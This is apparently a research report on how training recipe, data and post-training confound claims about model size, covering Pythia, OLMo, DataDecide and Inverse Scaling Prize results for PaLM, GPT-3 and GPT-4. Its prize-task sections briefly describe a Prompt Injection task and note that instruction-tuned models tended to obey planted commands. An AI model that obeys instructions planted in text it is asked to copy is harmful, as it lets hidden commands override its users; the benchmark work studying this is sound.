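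Pythia holds the number of training tokens fixed across model sizes, so the ratio of tokens to parameters falls as the models get larger. The 12B model is close to the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, while the 70M model has more than 200 times that many. A researcher can build a rough fixed-ratio series from the checkpoints, for example by comparing the finished 12B model with the 410M model at about 10 billion tokens. But that 410M checkpoint comes from the first 4% of its run, when the learning rate was still near its peak.

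Pythia also has only one run for each size and corpus. PolyPythias adds runs with new seeds, but only for models from 14M to 410M (*Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining*, 2026), so it can't show how much the choice of seed affected the larger models.

### Why one recipe may not suit every size

Using the same setting at every model size is easy to verify, but that setting may be close to ideal for one model and poor for another. Pythia's batch size may be an example. It is four to eight times the usual batch size for models under a billion parameters, and earlier research suggested that small models would train badly with it. A larger batch also means fewer updates on the same text. Ai2 used a published rule to choose a batch size for a 190M model and got 524,288 tokens, a quarter of the batch size used for Pythia's 160M model.

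EleutherAI also used an arrangement of the network's layers that other researchers had found to harm models under 6 billion parameters. It accepted these risks for consistency. Biderman and colleagues had no trouble training the small models, and all the sizes performed about as well as Meta's OPT models of the same size and token count. A large penalty for the small models is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible, because nobody knows how close OPT's settings were to the best at each size.

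OLMo 2 is a more direct example of a recipe that worked better at some sizes than at others. Ai2 developed the recipe on a 1B model, and Walsh and colleagues found that it carried over well to 7B, 13B and 32B. But they struggled to get the 1B model itself to benefit from 4 trillion tokens. It averaged 43.7 on their base-model benchmarks, against 47.9 for Gemma 2's 2B model and 51.5 for a 1.5B Qwen model. They suspect that the 1B model lacked the capacity to use so much text, and that below a certain size the best recipe may need data aimed at particular tasks. If they are right, a fixed recipe exaggerates the disadvantage of small models, which could do better with a recipe suited to their size.

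In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) treat badly chosen settings as a separate confound, so they set the learning rate and batch size by a rule based on model size. The comparison then depends on how well the rule works at each size.

### How far Pythia results carry over to current models

Pythia's training text dates from 2020 and is almost all English. The suite has no post-trained models, so anyone using it to study the effect of RLHF has to post-train them first. Training the largest Pythia model took about 2.2 × 10²² operations by the 6ND formula, and training Qwen3-8B took nearly 80 times as many. According to the token counts in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a factual recall study of both families, each Qwen3 model was reportedly trained on 120 times as many tokens as a Pythia model.

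*OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) compares Pythia with the first OLMo models on eight common-sense and science tasks. Pythia averaged 54.5 at 1B and 63.0 at 6.9B. The OLMo models, which used a newer recipe with different data and at least 2 trillion tokens, averaged 60.4 at 1B and 69.3 at 7B. Changing the recipe added about 6 points at both sizes. Increasing the size roughly sevenfold added about 9 points with either recipe, so in this case the effect of size was similar in the older and newer models.

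There is less reason to expect that for abilities Pythia models barely have. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) leaves out the models below 410M because they did poorly. On arithmetic, Biderman and colleagues found that models below 1B did badly even late in training. Flat scores across such models are little evidence about the effect of size, because the test is too hard for all of them. And if a behaviour reverses at 30 billion parameters, or only after several trillion tokens, no Pythia model can show it. A trend in Pythia is good evidence that size can have a given effect under one recipe, but weaker evidence about how large the effect is, or where it reverses, in a model from 2026.

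### Open and controlled are different things

A model family is open if outsiders can find out how its members differ, and controlled if its members do not differ in data, recipe or post-training. Pythia and OLMo are both open, but Pythia is largely controlled and OLMo is not. A company's private scaling experiments, such as the small models OpenAI used to forecast GPT-4's loss, may be controlled without being open.

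The table gives the recipes for the base models. Batches are in millions of tokens (M). Ratios use pretraining tokens and nominal sizes.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Later stages | Pretraining tokens per parameter | Batch in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B (2024) | 2T | None | 2,000 | 4M |
| OLMo 7B (2024) | 2.46T | None | 350 | 4M |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4T | One run of 50B | 4,000 | 2M |
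| OLMo 2 7B | 3.90T | Three runs of 50B, averaged | 560 | 4M |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5T | Three runs of 100B and one of 300B, averaged | 380 | 8M |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6.06T | Three runs of 100B and one of 300B, averaged | 190 | 8M |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93T | 100B, then 50B of long documents | 850 | 4M |
| Olmo 3 32B | 5.5T | Two runs, averaged, then 100B of long documents | 170 | 8M |

The first OLMo family is the closest of the three to a controlled one. Both sizes were trained on the same text in the same order for the first pass of about 2 trillion tokens, and the 7B model then began a second pass in a different order. The 1B model uses one embedding table for input and output, while the 7B model uses two, and their peak learning rates differ slightly. The open documentation is also inconsistent about the learning-rate warm-up. Groeneveld and colleagues list 2,000 updates for the 1B model in a table,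 but state in the text that every size had 5,000.

### Stages and averaging in OLMo 2 and Olmo 3

Ai2 trains OLMo 2 in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses more than 95% web text. The second, which Ai2 calls mid-training, is shorter and uses selected web pages, academic papers, instruction data and synthetic mathematics, while the learning rate falls to zero. Ai2 runs mid-training several times with the data in different orders and averages the parameters of the resulting models, except for the 1B model, which had a single run.

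Averaging affects what the token count means. Ai2 gives a total of 5.6 trillion tokens for the 13B model, which adds up all four mid-training runs, but each of the models averaged to make it had only 5.1 or 5.3 trillion. Averaging also affects scores. In tests on six mid-training mixes, Walsh and colleagues found that averaging three runs raised the mean multiple-choice score by 0.3 to 2.0 points over the best single run. On one mix, though, it cut the score on 200 school mathematics problems from 60.5 to 43.0. These effects matter for an OLMo 2 curve that starts at 1B, because it compares one unaveraged model with three averaged ones.

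The mid-training data vary as well. Mathematics, some of it synthetic, makes up 20.8% of the 50-billion-token sample, 17.5% of the 100-billion one and 10.8% of the 300-billion one, although the larger samples contain more mathematics in total. Such differences can greatly change the score on a single test. In one trial, Walsh and colleagues trained a pretrained 7B model on another 576 million tokens of mixed mathematics and web text, which added less than 0.02% to its training text. Its score on the 200 problems rose from 28.5 to 63.5, while its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, rose by 0.3 points.

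The peak learning rate does not follow size in any simple way either. It is 4 × 10⁻⁴ for the 1B model, 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the 7B, 9 × 10⁻⁴ for the 13B and 6 × 10⁻⁴ for the 32B. Ai2 cut the schedule short for the 7B and 32B runs because it was too long for them, while the 13B run completed it.

Ai2 trained the 32B Olmo 3 model with twice the 7B model's batch size at every stage and a different learning-rate schedule. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 also ran the 32B model's mid-training twice and averaged the results, and trained it on twice as many tokens of long documents as the 7B model.

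### Comparisons that the documentation makes possible

Ai2 releases checkpoints from each stage, so researchers can avoid some of these differences. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* compares the 1B, 7B and 13B OLMo 2 models over only their first trillion tokens. All three were still in pretraining on the same mix then, so mid-training and averaging can't affect the result. But the 13B model's peak learning rate was still three times the 7B model's, and its batch size was four times the 1B model's.

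*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) pairs checkpoints of the 7B and 32B Olmo 3 models at equal token counts, from about 8 billion to 4 trillion. The 32B model reaches each count in half as many updates because its batch is larger. But in the last pair, taken at the end of pretraining, the 7B model had trained on about 0.4 trillion more tokens.

*How2Everything* (2026) reports OLMo 2 scores on a benchmark of how-to instructions that show why models should be compared at the same stage of training. The 7B model scored 10.4 at the end of pretraining, after 3.9 trillion tokens. The 32B model scored 15.0 after about 3.6 trillion, 4.6 points higher on roughly the same amount of data. Mid-training then raised the 7B model's score to 22.3, well above the 15.6 of the 32B model's last listed pretraining checkpoint. Someone who compared the finished 7B base model with that checkpoint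 would conclude that performance falls with size.

### A possible recipe effect in OLMo 2's safety scores

Ai2 post-trains OLMo 2 with instruction tuning, then training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, then reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Walsh and colleagues used one instruction dataset for the 7B and 13B models and a slightly modified version for the 1B and 32B. The preference data include responses from the model being trained, so the same procedure produces different data at each size.

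The 1B and 32B models share one version of the instruction dataset, and the 7B and 13B models share the original version, so an effect of the dataset would produce a bend in the scores across sizes. Average scores on a group of safety tests do follow an inverted U, with 87.6 for the 1B model, 93.3 for 7B, 89.7 for 13B and 85.9 for 32B. But within each pair that shares a dataset version, the larger model scores lower, by 1.7 points from 1B to 32B and by 3.6 from 7B to 13B. Perhaps safety falls with size throughout, and the original dataset raises the scores of the 7B and 13B models.

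That explanation does not fit the numbers well, because a 32-fold increase in size would need to have less than half the effect of an increase from 7B to 13B. Walsh and colleagues also describe the changes to the dataset as minor. Differences in preference data, mid-training or chance could be involved. Unlike that of a less open family, the documentation gives researchers a list of possible causes and the files needed to test them, but settling the question would require new training runs.

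### The model ladder

Ai2 has also trained two sets of small models to compare scales under more controlled conditions. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a "ladder" of 16 models for *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They used four sizes, with 190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters, not counting embeddings, and trained each size at 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. All 16 models used the OLMo 2 pretraining data mix.

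Each size was trained at four token counts, so a regression can separate the effect of parameters from the effect of tokens. Each run's learning-rate schedule ended when its data did, so the shorter runs are finished models, not checkpoints from longer ones. The three larger sizes have 16 layers and 16 attention heads and grow only in width. Batch size and peak learning rate still vary with model size, according to a rule.

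The purpose of the ladder was to forecast the OLMo 2 7B and 13B models' scores after pretraining. Bhagia and colleagues first predicted each large model's loss on the correct answers to a task, L, from its parameters and tokens. They then converted that loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(L) = \frac{h}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + g$$

They fitted the constants h, k, L₀ and g separately for each task. The ladder used less than 1% of the compute of the two large models. Its forecasts were within 2 points on four of the eight tasks. Across all eight, the average error was 3.8 points at 7B and 4.2 at 13B.

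The method assumes that loss falls with scale and that accuracy rises as loss falls, so it can fit a steep or flat improvement but cannot forecast a reversal. A real reversal would appear as a large model scoring well below its forecast. A forecast error alone is weak evidence of a reversal, because the largest errors here, on the science questions in ARC Challenge, came from forecasts that were too low.

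The 7B target's pretraining had stopped before its learning rate finished decaying, so Bhagia and colleagues trained it for another 50 billion tokens to complete the decay. Otherwise, they would have been comparing it with small models whose learning rates had fully decayed.

### DataDecide

Magnusson and colleagues varied the training text and the model size separately. They trained 1,050 models, using three seeds for each combination of 25 corpora and 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, all at 100 tokens per parameter. Only the 1B models have three complete runs, because the researchers stopped the second and third runs at the other sizes early to save compute.

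The main question was whether a developer can pick the best corpus for a large model by testing corpora on a small one. For about 80% of the 300 possible pairs among 25 corpora, the ranking at 150 million parameters matched the ranking at 1 billion, compared with 50% for random guessing. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes gave no better decisions for the same compute.

This is encouraging for developers, but about 60 of the 300 pairs came out wrong. Some of those errors must be noise, because the standard deviation between 1B runs that differed only in seed was as much as 2 points for some corpora, so two such runs could easily be 3 points apart. But Magnusson and colleagues also found that the curves for different corpora often cross, though they had difficulty telling true crossings from noise. Where two curves cross, which corpus is better depends on the model's size,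 so correcting for a difference in data by subtracting a fixed number of points would be wrong at some sizes.

DataDecide uses a single ratio of tokens to parameters, so its curves show the combined effect of increasing both. Its largest model is also smaller than four of Pythia's eight. DataDecide is therefore most useful for checking whether a trend among small models depends on the corpus.

### Choosing a suite

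Pythia still has no obvious successor. *Learning to Read Out* (October 2026), a study of early training, used Pythia as the controlled family and OLMo 2 only as a check on a different architecture. It passed over Olmo 3, which has no pretraining checkpoint between updates 0 and 1,000, and SmolLM3, a 2025 model with checkpoints 40,000 updates apart. Those gaps matter less when comparing finished models, where the choice of family depends on which factors need to stay the same.

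| Suite | Largest model | Token count | Tokens per parameter | Training text | Batch size | Learning rate | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 12B | Same | Varies | Same text, same order | Same | Peak varies | One per size and corpus |
| OLMo (2024) | 7B | Varies | Varies | Same text and order in the first pass | Same | Peak varies | One at 1B, several variants at 7B |
| OLMo 2 | 32B | Varies | Varies | Same pretraining mix, different mid-training samples | Varies | Peak and schedule vary | One pretraining run per size |
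| Olmo 3 | 32B | Varies | Varies | Same stages, different amounts | Varies | Schedule varies | One pretraining run per size |
| Model ladder | 1.3B | Four per size | Same four ratios at every size | Same mix | Set by rule | Set by rule | One per size and ratio |
| DataDecide | 1B | Varies | Same | Same 25 corpora at every size | Set by rule | Set by rule | Three, all complete only at 1B |

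## U-shaped curves in the Inverse Scaling Prize, PaLM and GPT-4

The most often cited reversals come from companies' own model families, not from controlled suites like Pythia. In 2022, Wei and colleagues tested Google's PaLM models on the eleven winning tasks of the Inverse Scaling Prize and reported U-shaped scaling on six of them. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had reversed a decline on one of the same tasks, Hindsight Neglect. That task is still a standard illustration. The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models*, for example, uses it to explain inverse scaling.

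### How the prize worked

McKenzie and colleagues ran the contest in two rounds, with a top prize of $100,000. Entrants had to submit at least 300 test examples and a plot of how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on them. The contest drew 99 submissions. Eleven won third prizes of $5,000 each, and no entry met the criteria for a higher prize. Many entries showed inverse scaling but did not make a strong enough case that the failure would matter in the real world.

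Inverse scaling is easy to produce by accident or by cheating. If a true-or-false quiz had its answer key reversed, better models would almost certainly score worse. To check for this, the organisers had crowdworkers answer a sample of questions from each winning task. The workers agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time.

Entrants could also unintentionally pick examples that exploited a quirk of GPT-3. To guard against this, the organisers tested every entry on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind (the Gopher and Chinchilla families), which entrants could not use themselves. A winning task had to show inverse scaling on some public models and some private ones. This check is good but imperfect, because the private results helped decide which tasks won, and first-round entrants received theirs and could revise their datasets for the second round. PaLM and GPT-4 are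 cleaner tests in this respect, because their results came after the contest and played no part in choosing the tasks.

The contest's model families differ in how well they isolate the effect of size. According to Wei and colleagues, every GPT-3 model was trained on 300 billion tokens and every Anthropic model on 400 billion, so comparisons within either family aren't confounded by token count. Chinchilla's 7B model was trained on 199 billion tokens and its 70B model on 1.34 trillion, so the last step on a Chinchilla curve combines ten times the parameters with almost seven times the text. On Resisting Correction, one of the prize tasks, four families show signs of a U-shaped curve, but Chinchilla is the only one whose largest model beat its smallest, possibly because of the extra tokens.

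The largest Gopher and Chinchilla models illustrate McKenzie and colleagues' warning about comparing families by training compute. Both used about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, so they sit side by side on the contest's plots. But Gopher has four times as many parameters and was trained on about one token per parameter, compared with 19 for Chinchilla. A difference in their results could come from the number of parameters or the number of tokens per parameter.

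The table lists the winning tasks with the cause that McKenzie and colleagues suggest for each.

| Task | What the model has to do | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence exactly, mistakes included | Memorised text overrides the prompt |
| Memo Trap | End a famous phrase with a different word | Memorised text overrides the prompt |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | Memorised text overrides the prompt |
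| Prompt Injection | Copy a sentence containing a command without obeying it | Memorised text overrides the prompt |
| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid argument: if P then Q; not Q; so not P | Imitation of human errors |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | An easier task gets in the way |
| NeQA | Answer questions that contain "not" | An easier task gets in the way |
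| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | An easier task gets in the way |
| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds something new | An easier task gets in the way |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Misleading worked examples |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation whose answer differs from the latest example's | Misleading worked examples |

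### Two tasks up close

A Hindsight Neglect prompt starts with ten worked examples, each describing a bet someone took and correctly stating whether taking it was the right decision. In all ten, the bet happens to win if the odds were good and lose if they were bad. The model must then answer a question about a new bet. David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5. He plays and earns $5. Did he make the right decision?

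The expected value of the bet is

$$0.94 \times (-50) + 0.06 \times 5 = -46.70$$

so the answer is no. But a model that ignored the odds and looked only at whether David won would have got all ten examples right, and it would answer yes here. Small models guess, and score about 50%. Larger ones pick up the false pattern, and in the contest's model families accuracy fell below chance at around 10²² operations of training compute.

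NeQA is a simpler task, consisting of multiple-choice questions from an existing test with "not" inserted after "is" and the right and wrong answers swapped. In one example, the model must complete "A beagle is not a type of" with either "dog" or "pigeon". Small models again score near chance because they can't handle the format. Larger models can, but they associate beagles with dogs and miss the "not". Several families drop below chance, again at roughly 10²² operations.

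### PaLM with and without its smallest model

PaLM's largest version has 540 billion parameters and used almost five times the compute of any model in the original contest. Wei and colleagues tested it along with the 8B and 62B versions, using the contest's prompts and scoring. They added a 1B model that does not appear in the original PaLM paper.

The 1B model was trained with the same protocol as the others but on far less text. Wei and colleagues list 40 billion training tokens for the 1B model and 780 billion for each of the three larger models. PaLM is therefore a fixed-token series from 8B upwards, but the step from 1B to 8B multiplies parameters by eight, tokens by nearly 20 and compute by about 150. The smallest model supplies the high left-hand end of a U-shaped curve, so it matters a great deal whether that model is comparable with the larger ones.

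The table gives Wei and colleagues' scores for the standard prompts. The last column is this report's own calculation and describes the shape of each curve without the 1B model. Scores are accuracies in per cent, except for Prompt Injection, which uses loss, where lower is better.

| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Wei and colleagues' label | Without the 1B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped | U-shaped |
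| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped | U-shaped |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped | Standard |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped | Standard |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped | Standard |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Standard | Standard |
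| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse | Inverse, then flat |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse | Inverse |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse | Flat |
| Prompt Injection (loss) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse | U-shaped, barely |

Without the 1B model, only three of the six U-shaped tasks stay U-shaped. Sig Figs is the most convincing, with a 33-point recovery on almost 21,000 questions. NeQA has just 300 questions, but its 11-point recovery is nearly three standard errors. Memo Trap is doubtful because its fall from 8B to 62B is only 2.5 points, and with 936 questions the standard error of that difference is about 2. Prompt Injection becomes U-shaped, but a loss of 1.7 is hardly different from 1.8.

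Wei and colleagues open their paper with a graph of the average over the ten accuracy tasks. The average, calculated from their per-size scores, is 52.7, 36.5, 40.3 and 55.9, from the smallest model to the largest. The U shape depends on the smallest model, since the average rises with size across the other three.

A single task, Modus Tollens, accounts for 10 of the 16 points that the average loses between 1B and 8B, because its score falls from 100% to 0%. The correct answer to every Modus Tollens question is "Yes", so a model that leans towards "Yes" for any reason gets 100% and one that leans towards "No" gets 0%. Without this task, the averages are 47.5, 40.5, 38.4 and 53.6. These still form a U, and a shallow one remains even without the 1B model. The average therefore isn't a reliable guide in either direction.

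A 1B model trained on 780 billion tokens might have scored much the same, so leaving out the 1B model doesn't show that its short training caused its high scores. On Modus Tollens, scores fell from near 100% to near 0% in all the contest's model families, including those with a fixed token count, so one would expect PaLM's drop from 1B to 8B. But the evidence for the left side of the U then comes mainly from other families, and PaLM alone doesn't establish it.

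The right side of the U is better supported. The 540B model beat the 62B model on ten of the eleven tasks, though on two of them by less than a point. Both trained on the same number of tokens (1.4 per parameter for the larger model and 12.6 for the smaller), so extra text can't explain the improvement. Some doubt remains about the cause, because each size had only one training run and Wei and colleagues don't list settings such as batch size. Overall, the evidence supports the claim that PaLM's performance recovers at the largest size but weakens the claim of U-shaped scaling on six tasks.

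McKenzie and colleagues point out that although PaLM's performance recovers with scale on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA, the larger models still score below the small ones. The same is true of Modus Tollens if the 540B model is compared with the 1B. Of the six tasks that Wei and colleagues label U-shaped, only Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect end with higher scores than they began with. Wei and colleagues also caution that a U-shaped curve does not mean the task is solved.

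The prompt also affects the shape. When Wei and colleagues put one extra worked example in front of each question, nine tasks became U-shaped, four of which stay U-shaped without the 1B model. The choice of example also affected the 540B model's score on Pattern Match Suppression, which was 24.4 when each question came with a different, randomly chosen example, but 0.2 when every question came with the same one. Asking for step-by-step reasoning brought NeQA close to standard scaling, with scores of 53.7, 52.7, 69.3 and 89.0. Calling a task U-shaped therefore makes little sense without specifying both the models and the prompt.

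### The distractor-task explanation

Wei and colleagues explain U-shaped curves by proposing that each prize task contains a "distractor", an easier but misleading task. Small models can do neither the distractor nor the true task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the distractor, which large models can ignore. In NeQA, the distractor is to answer the question as if the "not" weren't there. In Sig Figs, it is to round by decimal places.

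Wei and colleagues did not test this, and they doubt that testing models on the distractor alone would be conclusive, because the skill the distractor requires may help with the true task as well as interfere with it. For example, a model needs to know what a beagle is to complete "A beagle is not a type of" correctly.

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) tested the idea directly on NeQA in *Beyond Positive Scaling*. They built a larger version of the dataset, with 1,718 questions, and split the task into answering the original questions without the "not" and telling a negated question from the original. In GPT-3 and its post-trained versions, the first ability grew steadily with size. The second stayed low and then rose steeply once models reached a certain size, which Zhang and colleagues call the transition point.

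A little arithmetic shows why this produces a U. Let q be the probability that a model picks the right answer to the original question, and n the probability that it takes the negation into account. Suppose the two are independent, and that a model which notices the "not" switches to the other option. It then gets the negated question right either by knowing the original answer and switching, or by getting the original wrong and failing to switch:

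$$\text{accuracy} = qn + (1-q)(1-n)$$

With n fixed, each extra point of q changes the accuracy by 2n − 1 points. If the model misses more than half of the negations, the change is negative, so more knowledge lowers the score. The percentages in the next table are invented.

| | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets the original question right (q) | 55 | 70 | 85 | 95 |
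| Takes the "not" into account (n) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Accuracy on the negated question | 45 | 30 | 22 | 86 |

The trend would be inverse scaling if the family stopped at the third model, and standard scaling if its smallest model already handled negation. Zhang and colleagues use this to explain why they found inverse, standard and U-shaped trends on one task, depending on the models and the prompt.

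They drew their 100 test questions from a set of 944 whose original versions already showed clear improvement with model size, so the steady growth of the first ability is partly due to selection. The decomposition covers only NeQA, where it supports the distractor explanation. That explanation remains untested for most of the other tasks, including Hindsight Neglect.

The most important result for separating size from recipe is that post-trained versions of GPT-3 reached the transition point earlier than GPT-3 itself. A more informative prompt also brought it forward. So a model can get past the distractor through a different recipe as well as through greater size. If a developer gives its largest model post-training that teaches attention to instructions, the distractor explanation predicts a U even if size does nothing to help. The explanation therefore doesn't settle whether size or recipe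 bent the curve.

### GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 charts Hindsight Neglect accuracy for five models: three GPT-3 models sold as ada, babbage and curie, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to McKenzie and colleagues, accuracy falls across the first four and jumps to 100% for GPT-4. OpenAI describes this as a reversal of the inverse scaling trend, similar to what Wei and colleagues found for PaLM.

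A lot changed between these models besides size.

| | ada, babbage, curie | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Outside estimates: 350M, 1.3B, 6.7B | Not officially disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Pretraining data | 300 billion tokens, if they match the published GPT-3 models | Text and billions of lines of source code | Public and licensed data, including part of a mathematics training set |
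| Post-training | None | Fine-tuning, with RLHF in some versions | RLHF, but possibly not in the version tested |
| Input | Text | Text | Text and images |

The GPT-3.5 column draws on *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which pieces together the history of these models from OpenAI's documentation. GPT-3.5 is the name for several models that all descend from code-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained on code as well as text, but differ in post-training. Differences in post-training alone can change a score by several points. On one test of opinions in laptop reviews, Ye and colleagues measured 92.9% for code-davinci-002, 86.4% for a fine-tuned version and 83.8% after RLHF, though the first figure comes from only 100 examples.

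The mathematics data in GPT-4's pretraining mix came from GSM8K. Training on its problems might help a model work out an expected value, but this is a guess, and nobody outside OpenAI can test it by retraining GPT-4 without them.

The chart also seems to omit the most useful model, the 175-billion-parameter davinci, which is not among the three that OpenAI names. As the largest GPT-3, it would have extended the GPT-3 series without a known change of recipe. McKenzie and colleagues tested a GPT-3 model of that size on Hindsight Neglect, but they do not list the plain GPT-3 series among those with signs of recovery. The jump in OpenAI's chart therefore appears only after the recipe has changed, as in the false U described earlier, but with several changes made at once.

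McKenzie and colleagues are unsure whether GPT-4 belongs to the same series as its predecessors. They also couldn't tell whether the GPT-4 in the chart had been through RLHF. This may matter less than one might think, since OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF. But an average over exams is weak evidence about one unusual task whose whole difficulty is interpreting the question.

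There is good evidence that GPT-4 solved Hindsight Neglect, but the published evidence cannot settle whether it did so because it was larger. PaLM provides a much better test of the effect of size, and its results of 20.0, 44.8 and 88.3% at a fixed token count make a role for size quite plausible. GPT-4's score is unsurprising given the PaLM result, but it adds little support for this role.

Hindsight Neglect was also only one task, and GPT-4's improvement on it did not extend to every other prize task. McKenzie and colleagues later obtained GPT-4 results from OpenAI on five others. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on Modus Tollens and Repetitive Algebra, did well on Into the Unknown, and had mixed results on Pattern Match Suppression. On Memo Trap, it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

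### GPT-3 with and without post-training

The contest also included a comparison between models with different post-training but supposedly the same pretraining. OpenAI fine-tuned versions of its GPT-3 models on human-written demonstrations and on model responses that human raters had scored 7 out of 7, a method it called FeedME ("feedback made easy"). McKenzie and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3 and the FeedME version of each.

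On NeQA, GPT-3 fell below chance at the larger sizes, but the FeedME series had a U-shaped curve. Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast on their version of the dataset, but two of them had created the prize task, so this isn't independent confirmation. On Repetitive Algebra, GPT-3 showed inverse scaling, while McKenzie and colleagues describe the FeedME trend as mostly U-shaped or standard. On Hindsight Neglect, the FeedME series showed some signs of a U-shaped curve.

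Post-training did not help on every task. On Resisting Correction, where the model must copy a sentence without fixing its mistakes, inverse scaling was stronger in the FeedME series than in the base models. FeedME models also had some of the worst results on Prompt Injection, perhaps because models that follow instructions better also follow the planted ones.

How much these comparisons prove depends on what the FeedME models were, including their sizes. McKenzie and colleagues list 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters for both series, but OpenAI had not announced the sizes of the models it sold. The figures match estimates by EleutherAI, which ran the models on standard tests and compared their scores with those in the GPT-3 paper. On a test of everyday reasoning, for example, ada scored 43.4% and the published 350M model scored 43.6%. EleutherAI calls the match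 suggestive, not conclusive. A forum post, *Model index for Researchers, are these descriptions correct?*, quotes an OpenAI page that lists the published 175B, 6.7B and 1B models as the nearest equivalents of davinci, curie and babbage. The page has no entry for ada.

Errors in these sizes would matter little. The models' test scores rise steadily from ada to davinci, so their order is almost certainly right. A wrong parameter count would move a point left or right, but it couldn't turn a fall into a rise.

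The training history is a bigger problem. Ye and colleagues report that OpenAI built text-davinci-001 from davinci, but text-davinci-002 from the code-trained base of GPT-3.5, although the two names differ by only one digit. If a researcher plotted the small "001" models with text-davinci-002 as the largest, the pretraining would change at exactly the point where a U-shaped curve turns upwards. McKenzie and colleagues avoided this problem by using the "001" models throughout.

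The fine-tuning may not have been the same at every size. In an index of its models, since taken down, OpenAI described FeedME as distilling the best responses from all of its models, and warned that models with the same training method might have had different training data. A small FeedME model may therefore have learned partly from the responses of larger ones, and the davinci version may have had data that the others did not. The contrast between the two series would be an interaction between size and post-training if the data were identical, but it could be ordinary confounding if the largest model had better data.

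In Anthropic's models, by contrast, McKenzie and colleagues found inverse scaling on NeQA, Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra, and they noted no exception for the RLHF series. Those models were tuned on dialogue, and the tuning may have had less effect because the contest's prompts were not in that format. Even so, there is no basis for a general rule that post-training turns inverse scaling into a U-shaped curve. The evidence does support the narrower claim that the GPT-3 and FeedME series have differently shaped trends on NeQA and Repetitive Algebra. Without the training data, we cannot tell whether the same fine-tuning affected large models differently or OpenAI gave them different fine-tuning.

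## Reversals in runs that share one recipe

Checkpoints from a single training run avoid the uncertainty about which data each FeedME model was trained on. They all have the same architecture and number of parameters, so model size cannot explain a score that rises and then falls during the run. Pythia also controls for data across model sizes, because its eight sizes were trained on the same text in the same order.

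### Prize tasks during Pythia's training

Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested all eight Pythia sizes at eight points in training, from 4 billion to 300 billion tokens. They used the ten multiple-choice tasks that won the Inverse Scaling Prize, a set that excludes Prompt Injection, and two versions of TruthfulQA. In MC1, the model has to give the one true option a higher probability than any false one. In MC2, several options may be true, and their total probability has to exceed that of the false ones.

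For each task, they regressed accuracy on log size, log tokens and the interaction between the two. Every size has a score at every token count, so the regression can separate the effects. A negative interaction means accuracy falls faster with training in larger models. The table gives t-values, which are estimated effects divided by their standard errors. Values between about -2.2 and 2.2 were not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

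| Task | Size | Tokens | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA-MC2 | −24.72 | −23.89 | −12.02 |
| TruthfulQA-MC1 | −10.90 | −11.45 | −2.97 |
| Memo Trap | −10.05 | −11.34 | −9.71 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | −3.20 | −9.58 | −6.37 |
| Hindsight Neglect | −4.22 | −4.69 | −2.88 |
| Resisting Correction | 5.13 | 5.63 | −1.89 |
| NeQA | 0.79 | −0.08 | 2.45 |
| Into the Unknown | −0.31 | 2.04 | 0.02 |
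| Modus Tollens | −0.16 | −2.13 | −1.50 |
| Repetitive Algebra | −0.49 | −2.11 | −1.00 |
| Redefine | 0.60 | −0.79 | −1.53 |
| Sig Figs | −0.59 | −0.74 | −1.46 |

On the first five tasks, accuracy fell with model size and with training, and it fell faster during training in the larger models. Inverse scaling on these tasks therefore occurs even when larger models train on the same text, and the same amount of it, as smaller ones. Pythia's peak learning rate also changes with model size, which may affect the results in the size column but not those in the token column.

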